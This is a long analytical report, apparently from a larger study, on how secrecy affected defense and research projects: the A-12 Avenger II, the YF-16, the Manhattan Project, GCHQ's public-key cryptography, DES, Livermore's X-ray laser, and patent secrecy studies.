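Secrecy delayed the discovery of the Avenger II's problems. Wayne Abba was the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance, and his office routinely checked the cost reports on large contracts. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) recalls that his office could not check the Avenger II's reports because the program was so highly classified. The contractors sent cost reports to the Navy every month, and the Navy passed them to the Secretary of Defense's office every quarter, but that office kept them under special access rules that shut out its own cost analysts.

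The analysts gained access to the data on 26 March 1990 because Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft programs. One of them read it that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. His superior, Gary Christle, checked the figures and within days told senior officials that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, did not press the warning. He thought Christle was knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on this program, and he relied on assurances from the Navy and the companies. On 26 April Cheney announced that the program would continue. On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion, and the next day the companies admitted that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Christle was new to the program because secrecy had kept him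 out of it, so the access rules weakened his warning even after he gained access.

Secrecy also hindered oversight in smaller ways. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program office did not send Navy headquarters a standard oversight report because the software for preparing it was on a mainframe at an uncleared site. In January 1990, security rules required a team of Pentagon cost analysts visiting the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth to hand over their notes to the company before they left. The company lost one set, then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over the notes of the officials who oversee it.

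Other programs had paperwork failures too. The General Accounting Office's (GAO's) *Information Security* (1986) had criticized Lockheed's poor control of documents from a special access program. A later GAO audit, *Special Access Programs*, found that the Pentagon was generally doing better at following its oversight rules for such programs. The Avenger II overrun came to light soon afterward, so better compliance evidently did not guarantee that the right people saw the right figures.

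But secrecy was not the main reason that senior officials learned so late. The Navy's official inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded in November 1990 that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. People with access had already seen the trouble. A Navy cost analyst calculated in July 1989 that the overrun could reach about $200 million. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected $500 million, but they withdrew the estimate after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed with it. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992) records that in December the Navy accepted a major design review although the contractors had not completed the work.

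Some officials also kept bad news to themselves. After the companies privately admitted in May 1990 that an overrun was very likely, Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's acquisition chief. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, told him not to bring his paper on the problems to the meeting. Calvert said he didn't want to present a problem without a solution, because he might be given a solution he didn't like.

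Secrecy made this behavior easier by excluding the people with the least reason to protect the program. If Christle's office had seen the figures in the summer of 1989, it might have raised the alarm most of a year earlier. But an earlier warning might not have helped, since Betti ignored the office when it did speak up. Christle and Abba, his colleague and admirer, also had an interest in concluding that their office should see more. Christle helped write the inquiry's recommendations, one of which was to fix gaps in oversight caused by security rules. Both men agreed with the Inspector General about the sequence of warnings, but not with the finding that Betti had erred in accepting the assurances he was given.

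Secrecy may help a small experiment, but using it to protect a large program from questions is much more expensive. In the model of cost passing, a manager avoids looking at a pilot study. On the Avenger II, officials avoided looking closely at full-scale development, when far more money was at stake. After canceling the program, the government sought the return of $1.35 billion it had paid for work the companies had not delivered. The companies denied that they were in default and sued.

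### The Lightweight Fighter, an open success

The Air Force ran its Lightweight Fighter program in public. In January 1972 it asked companies for a small, cheap and agile fighter, giving them a short list of goals instead of a detailed specification. In April it paid General Dynamics and Northrop to build two prototypes each. General Dynamics showed its first prototype, the YF-16, to the public in December 1973. The plane made its official first flight in February 1974, 22 months after the contract. In January 1975 the Air Force chose the YF-16 over Northrop's aircraft. It became the F-16, and more than 4,500 have been built.

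Have Blue, the Skunk Works' secret stealth demonstrator, took 20 months from contract to first flight, so secrecy gave it no obvious advantage in development speed. The costs were also similar, at about $38 million for the two YF-16s and $30 million for the two Have Blue aircraft. The comparison is rough because Have Blue posed a harder scientific problem, but was smaller and did not need to be capable of combat.

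The YF-16 had many of the same advantages as the best Skunk Works projects. Its designers were free to make trade-offs, and they used the F-15's existing engine. The Air Force could fly the aircraft and compare it with Northrop's competing design before deciding whether to buy hundreds of them, so it did not have to rely on either company's promises.

General Dynamics succeeded with the YF-16, which it built openly at Fort Worth, but failed with the Avenger II, a secret project it later worked on there. Talent alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference. This doesn't prove that secrecy caused the failure, since the Avenger II was a harder aircraft to develop, the contract was worse, and many of the engineers had probably changed by then.

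The Lightweight Fighter involved some internal secrecy. By most accounts, a few officers and civilian analysts who wanted an alternative to the larger F-15 obtained $149,000 for early design studies in 1969 and gave the work a technical title unlikely to alarm superiors committed to the F-15. If so, this was a small case of cost passing that required only a dull title, not a special access program.

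The table compares the three projects.

| | U-2 | YF-16 | Avenger II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secret, with few people informed | Public | Special access program |
| Urgency | Very high | Moderate | High |
| Money | CIA funds, paid quickly | Ordinary defense budget | Fixed-price contract with a ceiling |
| Technology | Existing engine, simplified airframe | Existing engine, new electronic controls | Composites its makers had little experience with |
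| Builder | One company | One company, competing with another | Two companies that were rivals elsewhere |
| First flight | About 8 months after approval | 22 months after contract | Never |

### How much three cases can settle

The Avenger II failed despite secrecy, a strong manager and a small program office, so even together these do not guarantee success. The YF-16 shows that a company can also build an excellent prototype quickly without secrecy. One case is enough for each conclusion because a single counterexample disproves a general rule.

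We can't tell from a few cases whether secrecy sped up or slowed down the U-2's development. Suppose a project either has or lacks each of six things: secrecy, a small staff, autonomy, assured money, urgency and talent. There are 64 combinations, and these three projects cover at most three of them. Projects also differ in other ways that may matter more.

The newness of the technology explains the results at least as well as secrecy does. The U-2 and the YF-16 both used existing engines, and both flew within two years. The makers of the Avenger II were still learning to work with its materials. Almost everything in the CIA's A-12 was new, and it ran late and cost twice the agreed price. But differences in the contracts could also explain the results, as could the fact that only the Avenger II had two companies sharing the work. Three or four aircraft are too few to show which of these factors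 mattered most.

Selection bias affects these cases too, since writers discuss the U-2 because it worked and the Avenger II because it failed expensively. Joseph and Poznansky reasonably chose cases that reveal how secrecy works, but cases chosen that way are a poor basis for estimating how often secrecy helps.

A better test would compare how two institutions handled the same idea when they differed only in how much they kept from their own managers. CORONA comes closest among these projects, but Sputnik went into orbit after the Air Force refused the idea and before the CIA approved it, so secrecy may not explain the different decisions.

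## Has secrecy served research whose answer nobody knew in advance?

Closed groups have made major discoveries in exploratory research, sometimes years before outsiders did. Secrecy did more harm afterward, when researchers had to catch mistakes, build on a discovery and put it to use. The evidence comes from four classified efforts: the atomic bomb project, public-key cryptography at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, a code-breaking method known to IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the X-ray laser program at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

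The table separates four outcomes: discovery, error correction, follow-up research, and practical use of the discovery.

| Case | Harm to discovery | Harm to error correction | Harm to follow-up | Harm to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Possibly some, before 1942 | Serious at the uranium plant | Some, among staff who did not know the purpose | None clear |
| Public-key cryptography | None clear | Some, as few people could check it | Serious | Little, as computers were too slow |
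| Attack on ciphers | None clear | Serious for outside designers | Serious, for up to 16 years | Mixed: one cipher gained, others stayed weak |
| X-ray laser | Unclear | Serious | Unclear | None, as no weapon worked |

### Free discussion inside the fence

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, he imposed need-to-know rules, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves argued that these rules improved efficiency as well as security, because they kept people's minds on their own work.

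The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that his scientists had to talk freely to one another and accepted that this meant tight controls against leaks. Anyone could read a document that would help them work more effectively. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before speaking.

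Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit the scientific staff but not others, such as technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the project's other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

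The outer controls were severe. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second one enclosed the town. Censors read the mail, and at first residents could leave the area only in emergencies. This was perimeter security with a few compartments left inside. Ben Rich later preferred perimeter security for Lockheed.

In 1944 the scientists discovered that one of their main bomb designs, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, would not work. Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would blow itself apart before the pieces had come together properly. In August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, and the scientists tested an implosion bomb the following July.

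Many people had to change problems at short notice, which was presumably easier because they already knew something about their colleagues' work. No laboratory that kept its groups apart faced the same crisis, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Even at Los Alamos, the research was only partly exploratory, since everyone knew that the goal was a bomb. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, later called the work "mostly engineering".

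### What the computing staff could do once they knew

Feynman gave the most striking numbers on compartmentalization in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk from about three decades later. The Army had picked clever young men with engineering ability and sent them to Los Alamos, where they ran punched cards through IBM business machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

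Richard Feynman's computing team at Los Alamos finished three problems in nine months without being told what the calculations were for. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose to them. Feynman recalls that they began working at night, needed no supervision and invented better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

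Not all of this gain came from telling them the purpose. Feynman also replaced a supervisor who had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he had stopped managing the group. The group then began running two or three problems through the machines at once. If that doubled or tripled its output, the other changes account for a factor of three to four and a half. But the men may have managed to run problems together because they finally understood the work.

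One of the group's inventions is better evidence than the totals. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbors, and so on. The group used to go back and repeat the work after such a mistake. During a rush near the end of the war, they instead ran the ten or so cards around the error as a separate deck. This small deck moved through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty, and the group then put the corrected cards back. People who didn't know what the numbers meant would have had less reason to look for this shortcut and less ability to judge whether it was safe.

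Feynman's lecture gave the men both information and a reason to care, and we can't separate the effects of the two. The same is true of Lockheed's titanium supplier, who learned at the same time what the metal was for and how urgently it was needed.

### A danger that nobody knew to mention

Compartments did more serious harm at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a plant was separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The staff kept measuring the uranium incorrectly. When Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos, the Army at first refused because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

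When Segrè did go, he saw workers moving a tank of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But the Army did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium. Feynman estimated that in water, a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

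Officers wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety rules without the physics behind them. He replied that the staff could not follow the rules reliably unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes. The plant's engineers then formed groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the equipment.

Feynman, a practiced storyteller, probably exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up, but the episode still illustrates why need-to-know rules can fail. The Army could not have told the right people about slow neutrons because it did not understand why they mattered. Segrè found the danger by chance, while visiting for another reason.

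### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalizing the research had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. His main example was that Americans had been slow to recognize that separating enough uranium for a weapon was practical, because the relevant facts were in different compartments.

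Some of the history supports him. In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of the right kind of uranium. When a British report on the subject reached Washington in 1941, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, locked it in his safe without showing it to the other members. But this happened before Groves joined the project, so it is weak evidence about the effects of his rules.

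Groves's project produced a bomb in less than three years, but that doesn't prove his rules helped, just as Lockheed building an aircraft quickly doesn't prove secrecy sped it up. A better argument for Groves is that the project had to produce enough uranium and plutonium before it could use a bomb, so faster physics at Los Alamos in 1944 might not have brought the date forward by much. The historian Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, emphasizes that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. To gain Szilard's eighteen months, the government would have had to decide much earlier to build the factories.

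Neither Groves nor Szilard was a neutral witness. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, a collection of letters, shows that Groves tried to learn whether Szilard had revealed secrets to Winston Churchill's science adviser, which could have led to a charge under the Espionage Act. Szilard had resented Groves's rules for years. Feynman's stories are believable evidence that compartments slowed particular tasks and hid a serious danger, but nobody has good evidence for a delay of eighteen months.

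Open discussion also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two scientists at Los Alamos, each spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. The Department of Energy notes that Hall's information added to Fuchs's and confirmed it. Restricting discussion between groups would have limited what they could learn, but perhaps not by much, since both worked on implosion and needed to know a good deal about it.

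### Britain takes down some of the walls

British codebreakers worked in strict compartments during the Second World War and had far fewer afterward. Tony Comer, formerly GCHQ's departmental historian, describes the change in siginthistorian's *Need to Know and Action-On* (2022). At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center, the senior security officer told newcomers that secrets they did not need were "an unnecessary burden". Managers discouraged staff from discussing their work with other sections.

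One result was that people came to value messages by how secret their source was. The section studying German experimental weapons could not get enough radio coverage of the networks that carried news of the V-1 and V-2, because those messages and the operators' chatter were uncoded and so seemed less important than decrypted ones. Comer also thinks need-to-know probably contributed to a long delay in securing Allied codes for the North Atlantic after decrypted messages showed that the Germans were reading them, though he warns that historians have studied this too little.

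By the end of the war, one section controlled all British radio collection in Europe and told everyone involved what it needed and why. It could then move receivers to the most useful work each day. After the war, GCHQ vetted its staff and let them share knowledge across most of the organization, but it strictly limited who outside could read its reports. It still gave extra protection to some especially sensitive material.

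This comes closer to a before-and-after comparison than most of the evidence, but the enemy, the technology and the staff also changed. Comer thinks need-to-know was probably the right principle in early 1940 but made intelligence work less effective for most of the war.

### GCHQ's discovery

The more open GCHQ then made one of the great discoveries in modern cryptography. Until then, anyone sending a coded message had to share a secret key with the recipient first, and somebody had to deliver it safely. In the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that managing them had become a serious burden.

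*Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the solution, public-key cryptography, by using padlocks in place of numbers. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box, locks it with one of Bob's padlocks and mails it. Even she can't reopen the box, but Bob can, and he never had to send anyone the key.

James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, was the first person known to have thought of non-secret encryption. He had assumed it was impossible, and *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) says nearly everyone did. Then he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver, who knew what the noise was, could subtract it. Ellis recalls in *The history of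 Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered in bed one night whether a written message could work the same way, and proved within minutes that it could in theory.

His proof used imaginary tables too large for anyone to build:

1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result.
2. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends back the entry.
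3. The recipient uses the entry and the original random number to look up the message in the third table.

The tables can be public because an eavesdropper who sees both transmissions still doesn't know the random number. Ellis had shown that this was possible, but he was weak in number theory and left others to find a practical method.

Nobody found one for almost four years. Clifford Cocks, who had recently left a doctorate in number theory, heard about the problem from a colleague, Nick Patterson, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. He worked out the method overnight. It depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while finding the primes from their product is very hard. Here is the scheme in Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, with tiny numbers:

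1. The recipient secretly picks two primes, 5 and 7, and announces their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 3. She raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 12.
3. The recipient needs two exponents. Because 5 × 5 leaves 1 when divided by 7 − 1, the first is 5. Because 7 × 3 leaves 1 when divided by 5 − 1, the second is 3.
4. He finds that 12⁵ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 12³ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 3, the message.

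An eavesdropper would need the two primes to find the exponents. The number 35 is easy to factor, but in 1973 nobody could factor the product of two primes of a hundred digits each.

Outside researchers soon made the same discoveries. RSA, the method developed by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, is a slightly more general version of Cocks's.

| Idea | GCHQ | Public researchers |
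|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Simple way to agree on a key | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Method based on the "knapsack" problem | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

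Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, found the third of these at GCHQ some time before he wrote it down. He had described a more awkward scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* in January 1974. GCHQ released the story only in December 1997. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Whitfield Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have invented the ideas independently.

Secrecy from the outside world evidently did not prevent these discoveries, and Cocks thinks GCHQ's culture helped. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that GCHQ staff present half-baked ideas that don't work because they care more about the solution than about who finds it. Nobody does this at a university seminar, he says. Academics have to learn the habit when they join GCHQ. Quist warns that secrecy can weaken scientists' motivation by denying them the respect of their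 peers. At GCHQ, though, losing the chance of public credit may have made people more generous with their colleagues.

### What followed in secret and in public

GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, whereas public researchers took only ten to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. The comparison is a little unfair to GCHQ, because both intervals could be matters of luck, and Cocks needed only one night. But he had the training that Ellis lacked, and GCHQ had to wait until it hired someone with it. Publication is a good way to put a problem in front of people with the right training without having to know who they are.

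The work was also harder to check. In August 1976 Williamson wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He had no proof that his method was secure. One of his improvements produced more secret key than the two sides transmitted, which made him suspect a flaw, and he asked colleagues to find it. He knew that outside mathematicians were publishing relevant work on how many steps a calculation must take, but he lacked the background to understand it.

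Nobody in public research had proved RSA secure either, but more people could attack a published scheme. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a method based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which items from a list add up to a given total. Shamir broke the basic version in 1982, so cryptographers learned to distrust the method within five years. GCHQ had never thought of it, so it had not discovered the method's weaknesses either.

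The closed group also seems to have missed a more useful result, the digital signature. With RSA, a person can apply the private key to a document, and anyone can check the result with the public key, which proves who approved the document. Ellis noticed that the two operations in RSA were symmetrical, but the only advantage he mentioned was simpler equipment. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that soldiers had little need for signatures because they mostly communicate with people they already have arrangements with, while businesses deal with strangers.

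Ellis began with the problem of managing keys, and Cocks says the aim was to save money on sharing them, so Schneier goes too far in saying that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. The more convincing part of the argument is that a secret organization knows only its own needs. GCHQ could not ask bankers or shopkeepers how they would use an invention it had to keep secret from them.

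Secrecy did less to hold back the method's use, at least in the 1970s. GCHQ considered the method seriously but decided it was too expensive, a decision Cocks still thinks was correct. Williamson estimated that each exchange would take a minicomputer about five minutes and produce 1,600 bits of key. Even if GCHQ had published the method in 1973, it would have been years before many people could afford to use it.

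GCHQ's secrecy probably set the world back a few years at most, because Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group worked on the same problem publicly. If they hadn't, the world would have lost a great deal. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman's ideas with providing the foundation for most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet.

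Cocks found out about RSA by reading *Scientific American* over lunch. He realized that GCHQ's mathematicians did not have time to keep up with all the relevant theory, and as chief mathematician he pushed for closer ties to universities. He later set up an institute in Bristol whose academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems and half on their own work.

### An attack kept secret for sixteen years

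IBM and the NSA kept another cryptographic discovery secret for much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of a 56-bit key and passes the result through eight small substitution tables.

IBM's designers had found a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the difference changes. If both messages have the same key bits mixed into them, the key cancels out of the difference:

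(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Here ⊕ marks the bits where two strings differ, so the attacker can follow a difference through that step without knowing the key. Only the substitution tables change the difference unpredictably. If they turn one difference into another more often than would happen by chance, the attacker can use the pattern to work out the key.

The designers chose tables that kept these patterns weak. The best known pattern for DES survives two rounds about once in 234 tries. An attack on all sixteen rounds requires this to happen six times in a row, which it does about once in 160 trillion tries (234⁶). An attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt an enormous number of messages that the attacker had chosen.

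Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to publish its reasons for choosing the tables, because doing so would have exposed the technique and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered and published the attack in 1990. They found that DES resisted it remarkably well and that small changes to the tables would have made the cipher much weaker.

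The secret knowledge therefore improved a cipher that everyone could use. But designers elsewhere did not know what to defend against. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL, and within a few years Biham and Shamir showed that their method could break it. Publishing the method in the 1970s would have helped FEAL's designers avoid this weakness. It would also have helped foreign governments repair their ciphers, which is why the NSA wanted it kept secret.

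Because IBM could not explain the tables, many cryptographers wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. But two outside critics, Diffie and Hellman, correctly warned in 1977 that the 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. Critics could test the length of the key because it was public, but they could only guess about the tables.

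The designers also seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. This attack uses simple equations relating the message, the coded text and the key that hold slightly more often than chance. It works better against DES than the differential attack, and the tables give relatively little protection against it. The NSA may also have known about it, but there is no public evidence that IBM did.

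Quist argues that classifying basic research rarely delays rivals for long, because someone else soon makes the same discovery. In the spring of 1939, for instance, three groups in three countries independently measured, within a few weeks, how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Cryptographic secrets, however, lasted for years. Hundreds of physicists were interested in uranium in 1939, but Cocks recalls that very few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Secrecy about basic research evidently lasts longer when few outsiders are working on the same problem.

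### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s the Livermore laboratory tried to turn a nuclear explosion into a beam weapon that could destroy missiles in flight. The bomb's radiation would heat thin metal rods until their atoms gave off X-rays. As these traveled along each rod, they would trigger more X-rays, and a beam would come out of the end a moment before the explosion destroyed the device.

The physics was uncertain, and the weapon's value depended largely on the brightness of the beam. A beam from a rod two meters long and a millimeter thick would be roughly half a kilometer wide after a thousand kilometers. Because so little of its energy would hit a missile, the laser had to be extremely bright to destroy one, or scientists had to find a way to focus it.

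Livermore could measure the brightness only by setting off a nuclear bomb under the Nevada desert. After a test in December 1983, its scientists reported strong evidence of a laser. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, quickly wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the work was ready for its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought this badly misleading because the scientists had not yet settled the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it.

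A year later, Teller told senior officials that a weapon the size of a desk might eventually shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Batzel again stopped Woodruff from sending his own assessment. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. His dispute with Teller became public in 1987, and the journalist William Broad later told the story in *Teller's War*.

Meanwhile, the measurements had come into question. The instruments used beryllium mirrors to reflect the X-rays toward detectors. Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's main rival, argued that oxygen contaminating the mirrors could glow when the bomb's radiation hit it, making the laser look brighter than it was. Some people at Livermore had similar doubts. A test with redesigned instruments in December 1985 confirmed that the earlier readings had been much too high. The program ended in the early 1990s without producing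 a weapon.

Teller's defenders pointed out that he had written about what the weapon might become, and Batzel said Teller was entitled to give officials his own opinion. Both points are reasonable, but officials judging claims about a weapon that might change the nuclear balance also needed the opinion of Woodruff, who managed the work and knew the data.

Secrecy was only part of the reason they didn't get one. Woodruff had every clearance he needed, but his own director stopped him. Secrecy made that easier because Teller's letters were classified, so independent physicists could not read them and object in public. Quist reprints a warning that highly classified programs at the forefront of science "stand a very high chance of going wrong" for lack of public argument and challenge. Here other scientists with clearances did find the technical mistake, much as the Pentagon's own skeptics provided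 a check on stealth. The correction took two years, and for some of that time officials heard mainly from the optimists.

Public science can also produce exaggerated claims, but it can sometimes correct them faster. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within six weeks several reported that they could not. But that experiment fit on a table. Few outsiders could have repeated a test that required an atomic bomb, even if Livermore had published everything.

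Livermore's unclassified work provides a closer comparison. In 1984 another group at the laboratory made a weaker X-ray laser by firing a powerful ordinary laser at a thin piece of selenium foil, and published the result in *Physical Review Letters* in early 1985. The group could repeat the experiment many times and vary the length of the foil to see whether the beam grew as the theory predicted. Physicists elsewhere could examine the data, judge the claim for themselves and build their own X-ray lasers. Much of the group's advantage came from not needing a bomb, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

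## What do measurements show about closed boundaries and research output?

Two large studies of patents find that other inventors build less on an invention while it is hidden from them. The effect of barriers between colleagues is much less certain. In one industrial laboratory, engineers seemed to gain more than researchers from talking to people elsewhere in the company. In some experiments, groups found better solutions when their members could not all see each other's work.

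### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defense. The applicant could not disclose the invention, receive a patent for it, or appeal the order. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

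Gross (2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*) used this mass release to estimate how secrecy had affected later invention. He traced 6,353 secret applications that eventually became patents. On average, these patents received over one and a half times as many citations as other patents of the same type and year. In this period a citation was usually a patent examiner's note that a new invention resembled an earlier one, so it is a reasonable sign that somebody had built on the idea. But simply comparing the secret patents with others would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions to keep secret.

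Gross therefore compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret only briefly. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 came out within months. He compared each secret patent with ordinary patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the secret ones did worse the longer they had been kept secret.

They did, but only among firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research agency. Gross estimates that secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940 and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the missing follow-up would have come three or four years after the original application. The gap faded after that, so secrecy seems to have prevented a few years of follow-up work without ending whole lines of invention.

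Contractors' patents showed no such loss. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, which may have been enough for their work to continue, but they also had a customer who wanted the next version. Gross found no significant effect on the chance of a citation when he pooled contractors with everyone else, so the result is less secure than if it had held across the whole sample.

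Firms were also more likely to stop patenting in a field after the war if the government had made a larger share of their wartime patent applications in that field secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small firms and those without government contracts. These firms may have kept inventing without filing patents, but Gross thinks many cut back their research, since large firms would have been more likely than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

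Lost sales could explain some of this. Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. A firm under a secrecy order lost both the right to profit from its invention and the chance to tell people about it, and Gross's estimates for firms combine the two effects. His citation counts also miss any follow-up before 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations.

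The secrecy orders kept the inventions hidden. New technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents from 1945, when the government lifted the orders.

### Publishing patents earlier

A later law reduced secrecy. Through the end of 2000, the US Patent Office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act then required the office to publish most applications after 18 months. While Congress was debating the idea, 26 Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to warn that early publication would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

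Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, found little sign of that. They collected 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 whose owners had also applied to patent the same invention in Europe. The European patent office had published applications at 18 months ever since it opened in 1977, so the new law did not affect these European "twins". The invention was equally good in both places, so if citations to the American application rose relative to its twin after the law changed, earlier publication was the likely reason.

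The American patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years, and the wait for the first few citations fell by 25 to 29 percent. Hegde and colleagues put the reduction in secrecy at about two years in their working paper and about a year and a half in the published version (2023).

The study also has the best statistical evidence that secrecy leads people to duplicate each other's work. After the change, very similar patents became less similar and applicants abandoned fewer applications, as we would expect if inventors were learning sooner that somebody else had already solved their problem. Jack Gordon also complained about duplicated work at the Skunk Works, but he was describing barriers between programs inside one company. Firms also spent more on research when the law sped up publication in their fields. An extra 16 months of acceleration was associated with a 4 percent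 rise in spending.

The method relies on American inventors not routinely reading European applications. If many did, they already knew about the inventions, and the harm from secrecy is greater than the estimate. The estimate would be too high, however, if published patents were cited more just because they are easier to cite, whether or not anybody learned from them. Applicants who cared most about secrecy could also avoid early publication by not applying abroad, and those who did are absent from a sample of twins.

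Both patent studies are about external secrecy. Most of their estimates measure what outsiders did with an invention once they could see it, the kind of follow-up GCHQ lost by hiding public-key cryptography. They don't show whether the inventors themselves worked better or worse behind the barrier. Hegde and colleagues do report one hint about internal secrecy. Firms did not cite their own patents significantly more after the law changed, presumably because their employees already knew about them, and compartments would take away that advantage.

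### Who talked to whom in one laboratory

*The Relation of Internal Communication and R&D Project Performance* (Allen, Lee and Tushman, 1977) describes a 1970s study of an American corporation's central laboratory, which had about 345 scientists and engineers. On randomly chosen days over fifteen weeks, each listed everyone they had discussed work with that day. Managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew.

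The projects were of three types. Research projects sought new knowledge or tested new concepts, development projects combined mostly known ideas into a new product or process, and technical service projects improved existing products. The table shows how performance varied with the amount of technical conversation.

| Conversation with | 14 research projects | 23 development projects | 14 technical service projects |
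|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the same project | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Others in the same division | No clear link | More talk, better performance | No clear link |
| Other divisions of the laboratory | More talk, worse performance | No clear link | More talk, worse performance |
| The rest of the company | Little link | More talk, better performance | Little link |

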